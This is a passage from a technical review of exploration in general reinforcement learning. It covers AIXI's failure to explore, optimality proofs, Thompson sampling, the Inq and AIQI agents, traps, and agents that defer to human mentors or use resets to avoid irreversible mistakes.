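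Take a bandit with one arm that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose the agent tries the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. At each of these steps its value is at least 0.1 below the best possible, because the current reward has a tenth of the weight. This gap keeps recurring, so the agent isn't strongly optimal, but it is weakly optimal because its average gap goes to zero. Each try lowers the values at that step and the steps before it by less than 1 in total, and the first million steps contain only 20 tries, so the average gap over that period is at most about 0.00002. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses this bandit to show that an agent's total losses can grow very slowly even though the gap keeps recurring.

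### Why AIXI fails even the weak standard

Suppose an agent chooses between two levers at each step. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives 0 before some step $k$ and 1 from step $k$ on, but the agent doesn't know $k$ or whether B will ever give a reward. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B never giving a reward, 1/4 to $k=1$, 1/8 to $k=2$, and so on.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent loses one reward of 0.5 on a failed pull of B, which lowers its value by 0.05. A successful pull raises its value by at most 0.5. The agent should therefore stop pulling B permanently once the probability that B ever pays falls below 1/11. A failed pull at step $t$ rules out every $k$ up to $t$, and the probability that B will ever pay drops to $1/(2^t+1)$. After a failure at step 4, this probability is 1/17, so the agent never pulls B again. If B starts paying at step 1,000, the agent keeps collecting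 0.5 per step when it could have 1, and its average gap from the optimal reward tends to 0.5.

A different prior only changes when this happens. The probabilities of all values of $k$ add up to at most 1, so the total probability of values beyond $t$ must approach zero as $t$ grows. If the prior gives "never" some probability and the agent keeps testing B without success, another test will eventually not be worthwhile. Whenever the agent makes its last test, there is an environment in which B starts giving reward one step later.

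Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Orseau disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) and extended the result to every static prior, meaning one that the agent fixes in advance and updates only by Bayes' rule. The result therefore covers ordinary priors as well as dogmatic ones, which someone has to construct on purpose. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key to Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Orseau returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

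AIXI makes no mistake, given its beliefs, when it stops exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes it as deciding that further exploration isn't worth the risk. In the lever example, pulling B at odds of 1 to 16 is a bad bet for an agent with that horizon. But an agent that turns down every bad bet can't be sure of learning the truth about its environment.

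### The "up/down" proof

Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any other agent could do better. They proved that, for any computable discount scheme, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every computable environment without chance. A policy is deterministic if the history completely fixes its next action.

In an environment where the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, the best policy is to play up forever, which has a value of 1/2. If $\pi$ is strongly optimal, its value here tends to 1/2. A run of downs is long if it covers more than a quarter of the weight on future rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a run of three is long, since the next three rewards carry 27.1% of the weight. At the start of a long run, the value of $\pi$ is at most 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the best value. This gap has to tend to zero, so there must be a step $T$ after which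 $\pi$ never makes a long run again, though it may still play down occasionally.

A second environment differs from the first only after step $T$. Up still gives a reward of 1/2, and down still gives 0 at first, but the down that completes a long run of downs gives 1, and so does every down after that.

Because $\pi$ never completes a long run after $T$, it sees the same things as in the original environment. Because it is deterministic, it also acts the same way, so its value never exceeds 1/2. An agent that started playing down would get 0, 0 and then 1 forever, which is worth 0.81 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Other discount schemes may require a longer run, but playing down is always worth at least 3/4. So $\pi$ stays at least 1/4 below the optimal value at every step after $T$ and isn't strongly optimal.

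The changed environment is computable because its program can contain the number $T$, so the proof doesn't need any exotic environment. A deterministic agent that satisfies the strong standard in the plain environment must at some point stop running long tests of down, and after that it can't notice if they become worthwhile.

### Limits from computation and from patience

The weak standard allows endless exploration, but no computable deterministic policy meets it either. If $\pi$ is computable, an environment can run a copy of $\pi$ to predict its next action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent never receives any reward, although a reward of 1 is available at every step. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that a simple change extends this kind of argument to computable policies that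 randomize. For example, the environment can reward whichever action the policy is less likely to take.

This limitation seems less serious than the failure to explore. The hostile environment has to contain the whole agent, so it is about as complex as the agent, and Lattimore and Hutter remark that the world doesn't generally appear to be adversarial in this way. They suggest that a computable agent might be weakly optimal in some extremely large class of environments. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018) shows that a limit computable agent can meet the weak standard. AIXI isn't even limit computable, so it is harder to compute than an agent with a better guarantee.

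The remaining part of Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 theorem covers a discount scheme in which the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$. At step $t$, half of the future weight lies in the next $t$ steps, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Under this scheme, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal.

Suppose playing up gives a reward of 1/2 and playing down gives 1/4, and the agent can unlock a reward of 1 only by playing down from some step $t$ all the way to step $2t$. A test that starts at step 1,000 therefore takes another 1,000 steps, and later tests take proportionally longer. If the reward doesn't exist, each test leaves the average gap at 1/64 or more when it ends, however late it starts. An agent that keeps testing therefore fails in the environment without the reward, while an agent that stops fails in an environment where the reward appears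 later, because playing down there has a value of at least 5/8, compared with 1/2 for playing up.

Hutter's guarantee for ergodic environments relies on the agent's horizon growing while the number of steps needed for thorough exploration stays fixed. But the class of all computable environments includes some where that number grows as fast as the horizon.

### Agents that keep exploring

With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that meets the weak standard in every deterministic computable environment. The agent has a list of these environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At each step $t$, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability $1/t$, which lasts about $\log t$ steps.

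The bursts take up only about 95 of the first million steps, so they reduce average reward only slightly. But they never stop, and they keep getting longer. Under geometric discounting, if an error in the agent's model makes it lose a given amount of value, some sequence of actions of a fixed length will expose the error. Eventually, a burst will happen to contain that sequence at a time when it matters.

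Isolated random actions wouldn't be enough. If an agent acts at random with probability $1/t$, independently at each step, it makes three random moves in a row with probability about $1/t^3$. These probabilities add up to about one in two million over all steps from 1,000 onward, so an agent that hasn't unlocked the reward for three downs by step 1,000 will almost certainly never do so.

The same thing happens when the opportunities themselves become rarer. Suppose the agent receives 0.5 per step in a room whose door opens only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The door may lead to a place where the agent receives 1 per step forever, or to nothing, in which case the agent loses one reward of 0.5 by trying it. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ has a chance of at most $1/1024 + 1/2048 + \dots = 1/512$ of trying the door by exploring after step 1,000, so it will probably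 miss all of the infinitely many later openings.

The weak standard doesn't count this as a failure. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a door that opens in a thousand steps has almost no effect on the best achievable value now, so the gap between that value and the agent's is large only around the openings, and its average tends to zero. An agent can therefore be weakly optimal and keep getting a reward of 0.5 forever, even though one step through a door would have doubled it. The strong standard does rule this out, but to meet it an agent has to take into account what it still doesn't know, rather than just explore less over time.

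### Thompson sampling, BayesExp and optimism

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, explores by acting as if a hypothesis the agent only partly believes were true. In the general version that Leike and colleagues studied, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. When the probability that lever B ever pays has fallen to 1/17, AIXI ignores B. A Thompson sampler still has a 1/17 chance on each draw of picking an environment in which B pays at some point. If B has already started paying in that environment, the sampler pulls it.

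Leike and colleagues proved that this agent's expected gap tends to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment, a property called asymptotic optimality in mean. This standard allows infinitely many serious errors as long as they become less and less likely, whereas the weak standard requires the share of time they take up to tend to zero. Neither standard implies the other. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling also meets the weak standard, although Cohen and colleagues later described the earlier result as a proof that it does.

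Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent follows the optimal policy for each environment it samples for a whole horizon. In an example from Leike and colleagues, checking for a hidden reward takes two moves. An agent that knew the true environment would turn back after the first move, but the Thompson sampler continues. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is then at least 0.045 below the optimal value, and with probability 1 this happens infinitely often.

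Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward while exploring. For example, a bandit might have 101 arms. One is known to give a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the 0.99 arm and never looks for the better one. A Thompson sampler that redraws after every pull tries about 50 arms before it finds the one that gives 1, and then needs roughly 5,000 steps to make up the loss, at 0.01 per step. It does find the best arm, as asymptotic optimality requires, but making up the loss takes far longer than the agent's horizon of 29 steps.

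BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, acts like AIXI most of the time but adds phases in which it ignores reward and tries to learn as much as it can. It meets the weak standard in environments that involve chance if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. That condition excludes the discount scheme for which Lattimore and Hutter proved the weak standard unattainable. Leike and colleagues point out that BayesExp explores the whole class of possible environments, so it learns to predict what would follow from actions it doesn't normally take. A Thompson sampler tries only what would be best in some environment it considers possible, so it may stay ignorant about everything else.

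An optimistic agent takes a simpler approach and acts as if it were in the best environment that still fits its history. If it gets the reward it expects, it has done as well as it could have, and if it gets less, it rules that environment out. With a finite list of $N$ deterministic environments, it can fall short of its expectations fewer than $N$ times, which is a much more concrete guarantee than any above. Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved guarantees for such agents.

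The method needs a restricted class of environments. If lever B can start giving reward at any step, the best remaining possibility is always that it starts now. The simple optimist therefore pulls B, gets nothing, rules out that starting step and pulls B again, forever. It gets 0 per step when lever A would have given it 0.5. An agent that knew that B either starts giving reward within ten steps or never does would waste at most ten pulls.

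### How Inq decides when to explore

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, that meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including those with chance. Most of the time Inq does what AIXI would do with the same beliefs. At each step it also considers what they call expeditions, which are plans for the next $m$ steps that maximize how much the agent expects to learn. Here learning means a change in the weights on possible environments, and the information gained is

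$$\sum_\nu w'(\nu)\,\log\frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)},$$

where $w$ are the weights before the expedition and $w'$ the weights after it. If $G$ is the expected gain, Inq takes the next action of the expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,G\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The first term keeps the probabilities for all expeditions from adding up to more than 1.

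Suppose Inq thinks there is a 2% chance that something good lies behind the door that opens on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and has nothing else to learn. AIXI wouldn't try the door at $\gamma = 0.9$ unless it thought the chance was at least 1/11. But looking behind the door has an expected information gain of about 0.1, so with $\eta = 1$, the one-step expedition alone makes Inq about 10% likely to try the door each time it opens. Longer expeditions that include the open door raise this further. Waiting doesn't reduce the 10%, because Inq's beliefs about the door stay the same until it looks. Over 20 openings, the probability that Inq goes through at least once is at least 87%.

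Inq explores less over time only because it runs out of things to learn. Cohen and colleagues choose a prior with finite uncertainty, so the agent can't keep learning substantial amounts forever. The expected information gain from expeditions of every length therefore tends to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Since each expedition is the most informative one of its length, a gain near zero means no plan of that length would surprise the agent much. By then its predictions are accurate even for actions it doesn't take, which AIXI's own behavior can't ensure. Choosing the action with the highest expected reward then gives nearly the best real reward.

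Inq chooses at every step whether to continue an expedition, rather than committing to all $m$ steps at the start. Commitment is what keeps Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal, even though choosing again at each step looks inefficient. Cohen and colleagues note that if an agent were locked into long expeditions, its value would plummet infinitely often.

### Why Inq doesn't contradict the 2011 theorem

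Lattimore and Hutter proved that strong optimality is impossible, yet eight years later Cohen and colleagues achieved it in a larger class of environments. They could do so because their agent, Inq, chooses some actions at random. Strong optimality is defined using a policy's value, which is an expectation that averages over the policy's own random choices. If an agent is certain to play down for the next three steps, the gap between its value and the optimal value is large now. If it will do so only with a small probability, the gap is small, even if it then happens to play down three times.

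Suppose an agent in the up/down environments plays down with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, or 1% at step one million. This probability tends to zero, and so does the gap in the environment without a hidden reward. The probability of three downs in a row is about $1/t$, which sums to infinity over all steps, so the agent is certain to complete such a run eventually, no matter how late the reward appears. The proof fails for this agent at the point where it infers a step $T$ after which the agent never makes a long run. That inference holds for a deterministic policy, because every long run produces a large gap, but a randomized policy can keep making long runs while its gap shrinks. This schedule would still fail in an environment that requires four downs in a row, because the probabilities of such runs have a finite sum. Inq avoids the problem by basing exploration on information rather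 than on a fixed schedule.

The up/down proof also covers geometric discounting, so the horizon doesn't explain the difference in that case. But Inq's guarantee does require a bounded horizon, meaning that the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted with age. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the discount scheme for which Lattimore and Hutter ruled out even weak optimality. With a growing horizon, the agent might need to predict further ahead faster than it can learn to do so. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they haven't proved it. There is also a computational limit, since no computer can run Inq on the full class.

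### A universal agent that doesn't plan

AIQI, the model-free agent that Kim and Lee published in February 2026, predicts its own future reward instead of planning, and acts at random with a fixed probability $\tau$. Their theorem requires $\tau$ to be at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ for a final gap of at most $\varepsilon$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent can act at random in at most one step in a thousand on average.

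A fixed exploration rate solves the problem of a shrinking one. With two actions, AIQI always has a probability of at least 0.0005 of playing down, so it has at least one chance in eight billion of playing it three times in a row from any given step. Because this minimum never shrinks, the run is certain to happen again and again. AIQI can never become exactly optimal, because it never stops taking some random actions, but its designers can make the final gap as small as they like.

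The proof assumes what game theorists call a grain of truth, which here means that AIQI's collection of predictors includes the correct one. Such a collection is hard to find because the reward AIQI will get depends on how it acts, which in turn depends on the predictors in the collection. Kim and Lee use a known solution, reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. AIXI doesn't have this problem because its collection has to include the correct environment but not a correct prediction of AIXI itself.

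Another drawback of giving up the model is that AIQI may fail to learn from a record of someone else's actions, whereas AIXI can learn from one whenever any policy could. Kim and Lee describe a task where an agent gets a reward of 1 for playing action 1 throughout an episode, a small guaranteed reward for opening with any other action, and nothing if it opens with action 1 and then deviates. Suppose the guaranteed reward is 0.3 and the record comes from a player who finishes the full sequence in only 15% of the episodes that open with action 1. AIQI learns that opening with action 1 brings 0.15 on average, so it prefers the guaranteed reward. A planner with an accurate model would see that the low average comes from the player's later moves and that it could play those moves correctly.

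### Exploration without a deadline

AIXI already plans without any limit, so more planning couldn't have fixed it. BayesExp and Inq keep AIXI's planner and add exploration, and Lattimore and Hutter expected that AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in bursts, as their own agent does. Kim and Lee had to add random actions to Self-AIXI, the agent that learns to predict its own behavior, to prove it near-optimal. This is good evidence that exploration is a separate requirement that no amount of planning can replace. It is much weaker evidence about which of the two is harder in practice, because most of these theories ignore the computation that planning requires.

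When an agent's planning is limited, poor exploration is hard to separate from poor planning. Cohen and colleagues tested runnable versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on grids with a single hidden dispenser of rewards, with plans limited to six steps. All three did about equally well on a 10 by 10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp both did better than Thompson sampling on a 20 by 20 grid. Cohen and colleagues think the Thompson sampler did worse because it often sampled an environment whose dispenser was more than six steps away, couldn't plan a route to it and wandered at random. The other two always had a reason to head for cells they hadn't visited.

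Kim and Lee's experiments suggest, by contrast, that planning can be a poor use of limited computing time, at least in small tasks. They compared a runnable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation of AIXI that plans by searching ahead, on a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker and a small grid. Given the same computing time, AIQI did better in all three. MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play in these games, but only with orders of magnitude more computation.

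A bigger weakness of the guarantees is that they don't limit how long learning takes. Suppose exposing an error in the agent's model takes 29 particular moves in a row, with two choices at each. A burst of random moves gets them all right about once in 537 million tries. The agent that explores in bursts has started only about $\ln n$ bursts by step $n$, so it would need around $e^{537{,}000{,}000}$ steps, a number with more than 230 million digits. Inq doesn't have to guess the moves, but it chooses each step of a ten-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/1,100. Unless its other choices happen to match the expedition, it completes fewer than one in $10^{30}$ of these expeditions.

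A cleverer design could improve on these figures, but no agent can be guaranteed to meet a fixed deadline in every computable environment. If a reward requires a secret code of 50 binary moves, and wrong attempts reveal nothing, any agent will need hundreds of trillions of attempts on average, and there is always an environment with a longer code. Leike and colleagues therefore think that concrete rates of convergence are probably impossible for classes this large. An agent can have a useful deadline only if someone narrows down the possible environments, as with the optimist's finite list, or gives it a prior that favors roughly the right ones.

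Cohen and colleagues write that strong asymptotic optimality is "not a guarantee of efficacy". An agent can meet this standard without avoiding traps, and an agent that must try everything its beliefs leave open will eventually try things it can't undo.

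## Exploration where mistakes cannot be undone

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of a trap, a situation with low reward that no later action can escape. An agent gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, its reward is 0 from then on, whatever it does. In a second environment, $a$ and $b$ swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by taking one of the actions. If it starts with $a$ with probability $p$, it falls into the trap with probability $1-p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second. Whatever $p$ is, at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so in that environment the agent loses at least half the available reward on average.

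Learning theorists usually measure such losses as regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward it would have collected by following a better policy from the start. They want the average regret per step to go to zero, but traps make this impossible without outside knowledge.

Most of the theory avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity. In the loose sense used in this debate, an environment is ergodic if a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. (Hutter's guarantee for Bayes-optimal agents needs a stricter version.) The agent then loses no more from a mistake than the time it takes to recover. Such assumptions are still common. Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal write in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) that most results on how much data an agent needs to maximize its long-run average reward require ergodicity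 or a simulator that the agent can query at will. Their own result needs a weaker assumption, but that assumption still excludes Kosoy's example.

Asymptotic optimality doesn't rule out traps, but it measures the agent's performance only from its current position. An agent that takes $b$ at the first step of Kosoy's example never gets any reward again, yet it meets the strong standard from the second step on.

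### Destroyed or incapacitated

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved that an asymptotically optimal agent will almost certainly fall into a trap if its environment is dangerous enough.

They assume that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities, and that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. The agent can still receive the top reward often. For example, if the reward alternates between 1 and 0, the value at $\gamma = 0.9$ never exceeds 0.53.

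The remaining ingredient is a definition of when an event stays within the agent's reach. An event is accessible infinitely often if three things hold:

- A situation that a computer program could recognize keeps recurring.
- Some computable plan of fixed length, started in that situation, would bring the event about.
- The plan works with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$ every time.

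If a warehouse robot keeps passing an open stairwell, and driving forward for three steps from there would wreck it with a probability of at least 10%, then its destruction is accessible infinitely often. An event that is not accessible infinitely often becomes inaccessible.

The theorem is that any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The proof resembles the up/down argument. Suppose first that a single step towards the stairs is enough to endanger the robot, and that the robot keeps passing the stairwell forever but takes this step only seven times. Some computable environment is identical to the real one except that the eighth such step leads to a reward of 1 forever. The robot never takes that step, so it behaves the same in both environments and its value stays below 1 by some margin. But in the altered environment, the best possible value is 1 every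 time the robot passes the stairs. The gap between the robot's value and the best possible value therefore does not shrink to zero, which contradicts strong optimality.

The same argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. If a robot completes the first two steps of a three-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step from the end, and the argument applies to that last step. The agent therefore carries out every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often from any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, a result Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the "Try Everything" lemma. If each attempt has a 10% risk of destroying the robot, its probability of surviving ten attempts is at most 35%, and its probability of surviving a hundred is at most 0.003%.

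When applied to the event "the agent is destroyed", the theorem implies that the agent either is destroyed or reaches a point after which it has no recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. The three call the second outcome incapacitation. They compare it with psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-harm, so keeping someone entirely safe means taking away a great deal. They grant that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the capacity to destroy itself. The proof holds however destruction is defined, whether as all later rewards being zero or as the agent's actions no longer affecting what it observes.

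The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it holds only when the dangerous situation makes up a lasting share of the agent's time. Such an agent may ignore a stairwell that it passes only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, just as it may ignore a door that opens only at those steps.

### How much the premises carry

The assumption about heaven matters least. A designer could violate it by giving the agent near-maximal rewards forever and ensuring it knows this, but the agent could then stop exploring, so its policy would effectively stop changing. For the known asymptotically optimal agents (Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling), the conclusion holds even without the assumption.

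The theorem depends far more on requiring the agent to be optimal in every computable environment. These environments include a world in which a robot reaches paradise by driving down the stairs for the eighth time, but no engineer would design a robot to check for that. The proof no longer works if the agent can rule out such worlds from the start. AIXI keeps them in its prior but may give them too little weight to act on, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider reasonable in light of their theorem. The theorem is therefore a much better argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal than against capable agents in general.

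"Incapacitated" also covers agents that have only made themselves harder to destroy. An agent might protect itself better and better, so that the most dangerous thing it could do carries a 1/4 risk of destruction at the first opportunity, 1/9 at the next, then 1/16 and so on. These risks eventually fall below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, so the agent's destruction counts as inaccessible. Yet even if the agent takes every one of these risks, it has a 50% chance of surviving forever. If it survives, it is incapacitated by definition.

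The theorem also doesn't predict what will happen in any finite time, since a policy can treat short histories differently from long ones. An agent could avoid the stairs for its first trillion steps, explore like Inq afterward, and still meet the strong standard. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a robot with a ten-year working life will wreck itself. An agent that fails the standard isn't necessarily safe, either. In Kosoy's example, a Bayes-optimal agent that assigns equal probability to both environments has a 50% chance of ending up in the trap.

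### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Most of the time it does what AIXI would do with the same beliefs. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, perhaps a human, who picks the action. Mentee has one prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies, and it updates the second only when the mentor acts.

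It decides when to hand over by asking how much it would learn, in the same sense as for Inq. The probability that the mentor chooses the next action is

$$\beta = \frac{A_1}{1\cdot 2} + \frac{A_2}{2\cdot 3} + \frac{A_3}{3\cdot 4} + \dots,$$

where $A_m$ measures the appeal of $m$ steps of mentoring. To find it, Mentee takes the information it expects to gain from those $m$ steps, together with the same estimate from each of the previous $m-1$ steps. It multiplies each estimate by $\eta/m$, where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses, caps the result at 1 and averages the $m$ numbers. (Steps before the start of its life count as zero.) The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so $\beta$ is a proper probability. Including the recent past makes it more likely that a mentor who has just taken over keeps control for several steps. With $\eta = 1$, if a single step of mentoring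 would bring 0.1 units of information, the one-step term alone gives the mentor a 5% chance of taking over.

As with Inq, the probability of exploring, here by handing control to the mentor, goes to zero as Mentee runs out of things to learn. By then it accurately predicts what would happen if the mentor took charge, and also what follows from its own actions, since it observes those all the time. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would predict this and switch to it. In the limit, its value is therefore at least as high as the mentor's, and possibly higher. The proof requires a bounded horizon, and the two priors must include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

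The mentor has to be someone who won't cause whatever disaster the designers fear, but doesn't have to be good at the task. In surgery, avoiding disaster probably requires a surgeon. Having the mentor act is also different from having the mentor veto risky actions. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because they would never think of them, and they might not recognize the danger if an agent proposed one.

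This guarantee has the same loophole as asymptotic optimality, since it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position. If Mentee is in a trap, the mentor can't do any better. Mentee can still enter a trap when it isn't exploring, because it then acts on its own beliefs, which may be wrong about places it has never seen. Cohen, Catt and Hutter state that only Mentee's exploration is safe.

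A runnable version was tested on a 10 by 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, and entering a trap gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. An agent that steps into ten unknown cells has about an 11% chance of avoiding every trap.

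Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, all of which explored until they fell into a trap. It also did better than its mentor, while handing control to the mentor on only about 6.7% of steps. But the test was favorable to Mentee, because the mentor never made a fatal mistake and Mentee started with the correct assumption that the mentor chose at random among some subset of the four directions in each cell.

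### What other algorithms ask of a helper

Kosoy's agent can act itself or let an advisor act and watch what happens. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which pairs a finite-state environment with a guess about how the advisor behaves. Like a Thompson sampler, it draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. It takes each action itself only if the advisor might take the same action in that state under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, the advisor acts instead.

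The check works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never destroys long-run value. The advisor must also have at least some small probability of taking the best action. An earlier version of the setting, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had an advisor who knew both the environment and the reward, and its guarantee required the best action to be the advisor's most likely choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxed this to the condition above, which can be very weak. For example, an advisor who pulls arms at random satisfies it in a bandit without traps.

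In return, the agent approaches the best possible performance from the start of its life, not just from wherever it ends up. The bound on its regret, as a share of the maximum reward, shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Raising $\gamma$ from $0.99$ to $0.999999$ makes the horizon about ten thousand times longer but requires only about ten times as many delegations. The weakness is that the result assumes a finite list of states. A robot's cameras never record exactly the same scene twice, so an agent in the real world has to decide which scenes are similar enough to count as the same.

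Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that restriction and first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Their construction divides situations into many sections, and knowing the right action in one gives no information about the others. With 10,000 sections, a single error has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But an agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten. It makes around 450,000 errors and has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

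The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in ordinary, harmless settings. It also needs what Plaut and his co-authors call local generalization, which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually calls for the same decision as a 3.1 mm spot. The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. It acts on the prediction if the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm keeps errors rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As the agent's planned lifetime grows, the total risk of catastrophe it adds beyond the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

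*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to collecting reward, in environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently. If the mentor ends up in heaven and the agent in hell, the agent falls short of this standard even if it acts as well as possible in hell. This closes the loophole in Mentee's guarantee.

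The agent has to ask for a lot of help. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions in $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 3% of a million steps for $n = 1$ but 53% for $n = 10$, and the agent with $n = 10$ would need $10^{44}$ steps to bring the share down to 1%. The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

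Their mentor can be mediocre or even dangerous, since the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to use an agent for a high-stakes task if no reliably safe mentor exists. Finding a safe helper is a problem for every method here, because the helper has to act well in situations the agent has created. A surgeon can take over a routine operation from a robot, but may not know what is safe once the robot has done something no surgeon would do.

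In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) let the agent abstain instead of relying on a helper. They prove that its average regret goes to zero in a type of bandit where a single choice can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Abstaining has to be safe, as it is for a diagnostic program that can decline to answer but not for a car in the middle of a junction.

### Resets and their price

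Designers of practical agents mostly deal with traps by removing them. If the environment in Kosoy's example restarts every 100 steps, an agent that makes the wrong first choice loses at most 100 steps of reward. Over a million steps that is at most 0.01% of the total, and the agent has learned which action is safe. Restarting a game or simulator takes almost no effort, and Go-Explore, an algorithm for games with rare rewards, uses saved states to return to promising places.

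*Learning to Undo* (2025) measured the benefit of undoing actions by adding a rollback operation to Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward each action leads to. In two benchmark environments, the agent had over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions and collected roughly 55–66% more reward. The rollback operation was the critical part of the method.

Language-model agents that work on code can have a similar way to undo mistakes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system that saves the state of the environment and the agent's working context before each action. A rollback restores both, but a separate memory keeps what the agent learned from the failed attempt. This is close to ideal for exploration because the agent can undo the damage from a mistake and still learn from it.

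Undoing a mistake works only as far as the system can restore the world. According to Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026), exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without someone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A deleted file can meet these conditions, but an email that someone has read can't. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools available to software agents into five classes and put 115 of them, about 21%, in the least reversible one. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two reviewed a sample with AI assistance, he agreed with about half and rated most of the others as harder to reverse.

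Simulators also omit details, and Kosoy points out that training in one doesn't help with a spacecraft or an operation if the missing details matter. Plaut and colleagues expect any sufficiently general agent to meet situations in the real world that its training didn't cover.

Every reset takes work when a robot learns in the physical world. *CRONOS* (2026) studies robot arms that practice one task after another without a reset in between. If an object falls off the table, the robot can't complete the task, so it gets zero reward from then on and has nothing to learn from. Training the robot to tidy up after itself helped less than having someone reset the scene whenever it became unrecoverable, partly because the robot could also get stuck while practicing tidying.

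Some setups reduce the human labor of resetting the scene. In *ENPIRE* (2026), software agents restore the scene with programmed robot movements, often directly to the start of the hardest part, such as seating a graphics card in its slot. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes earlier work in which a robot hand trained for over 60 hours without human resets, on tasks chosen so that finishing one set up another. But each attempt still takes robot time, wears down parts and may need a person's attention, so the robot must choose which attempts are worth making.

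## Exploration when rewards are rare

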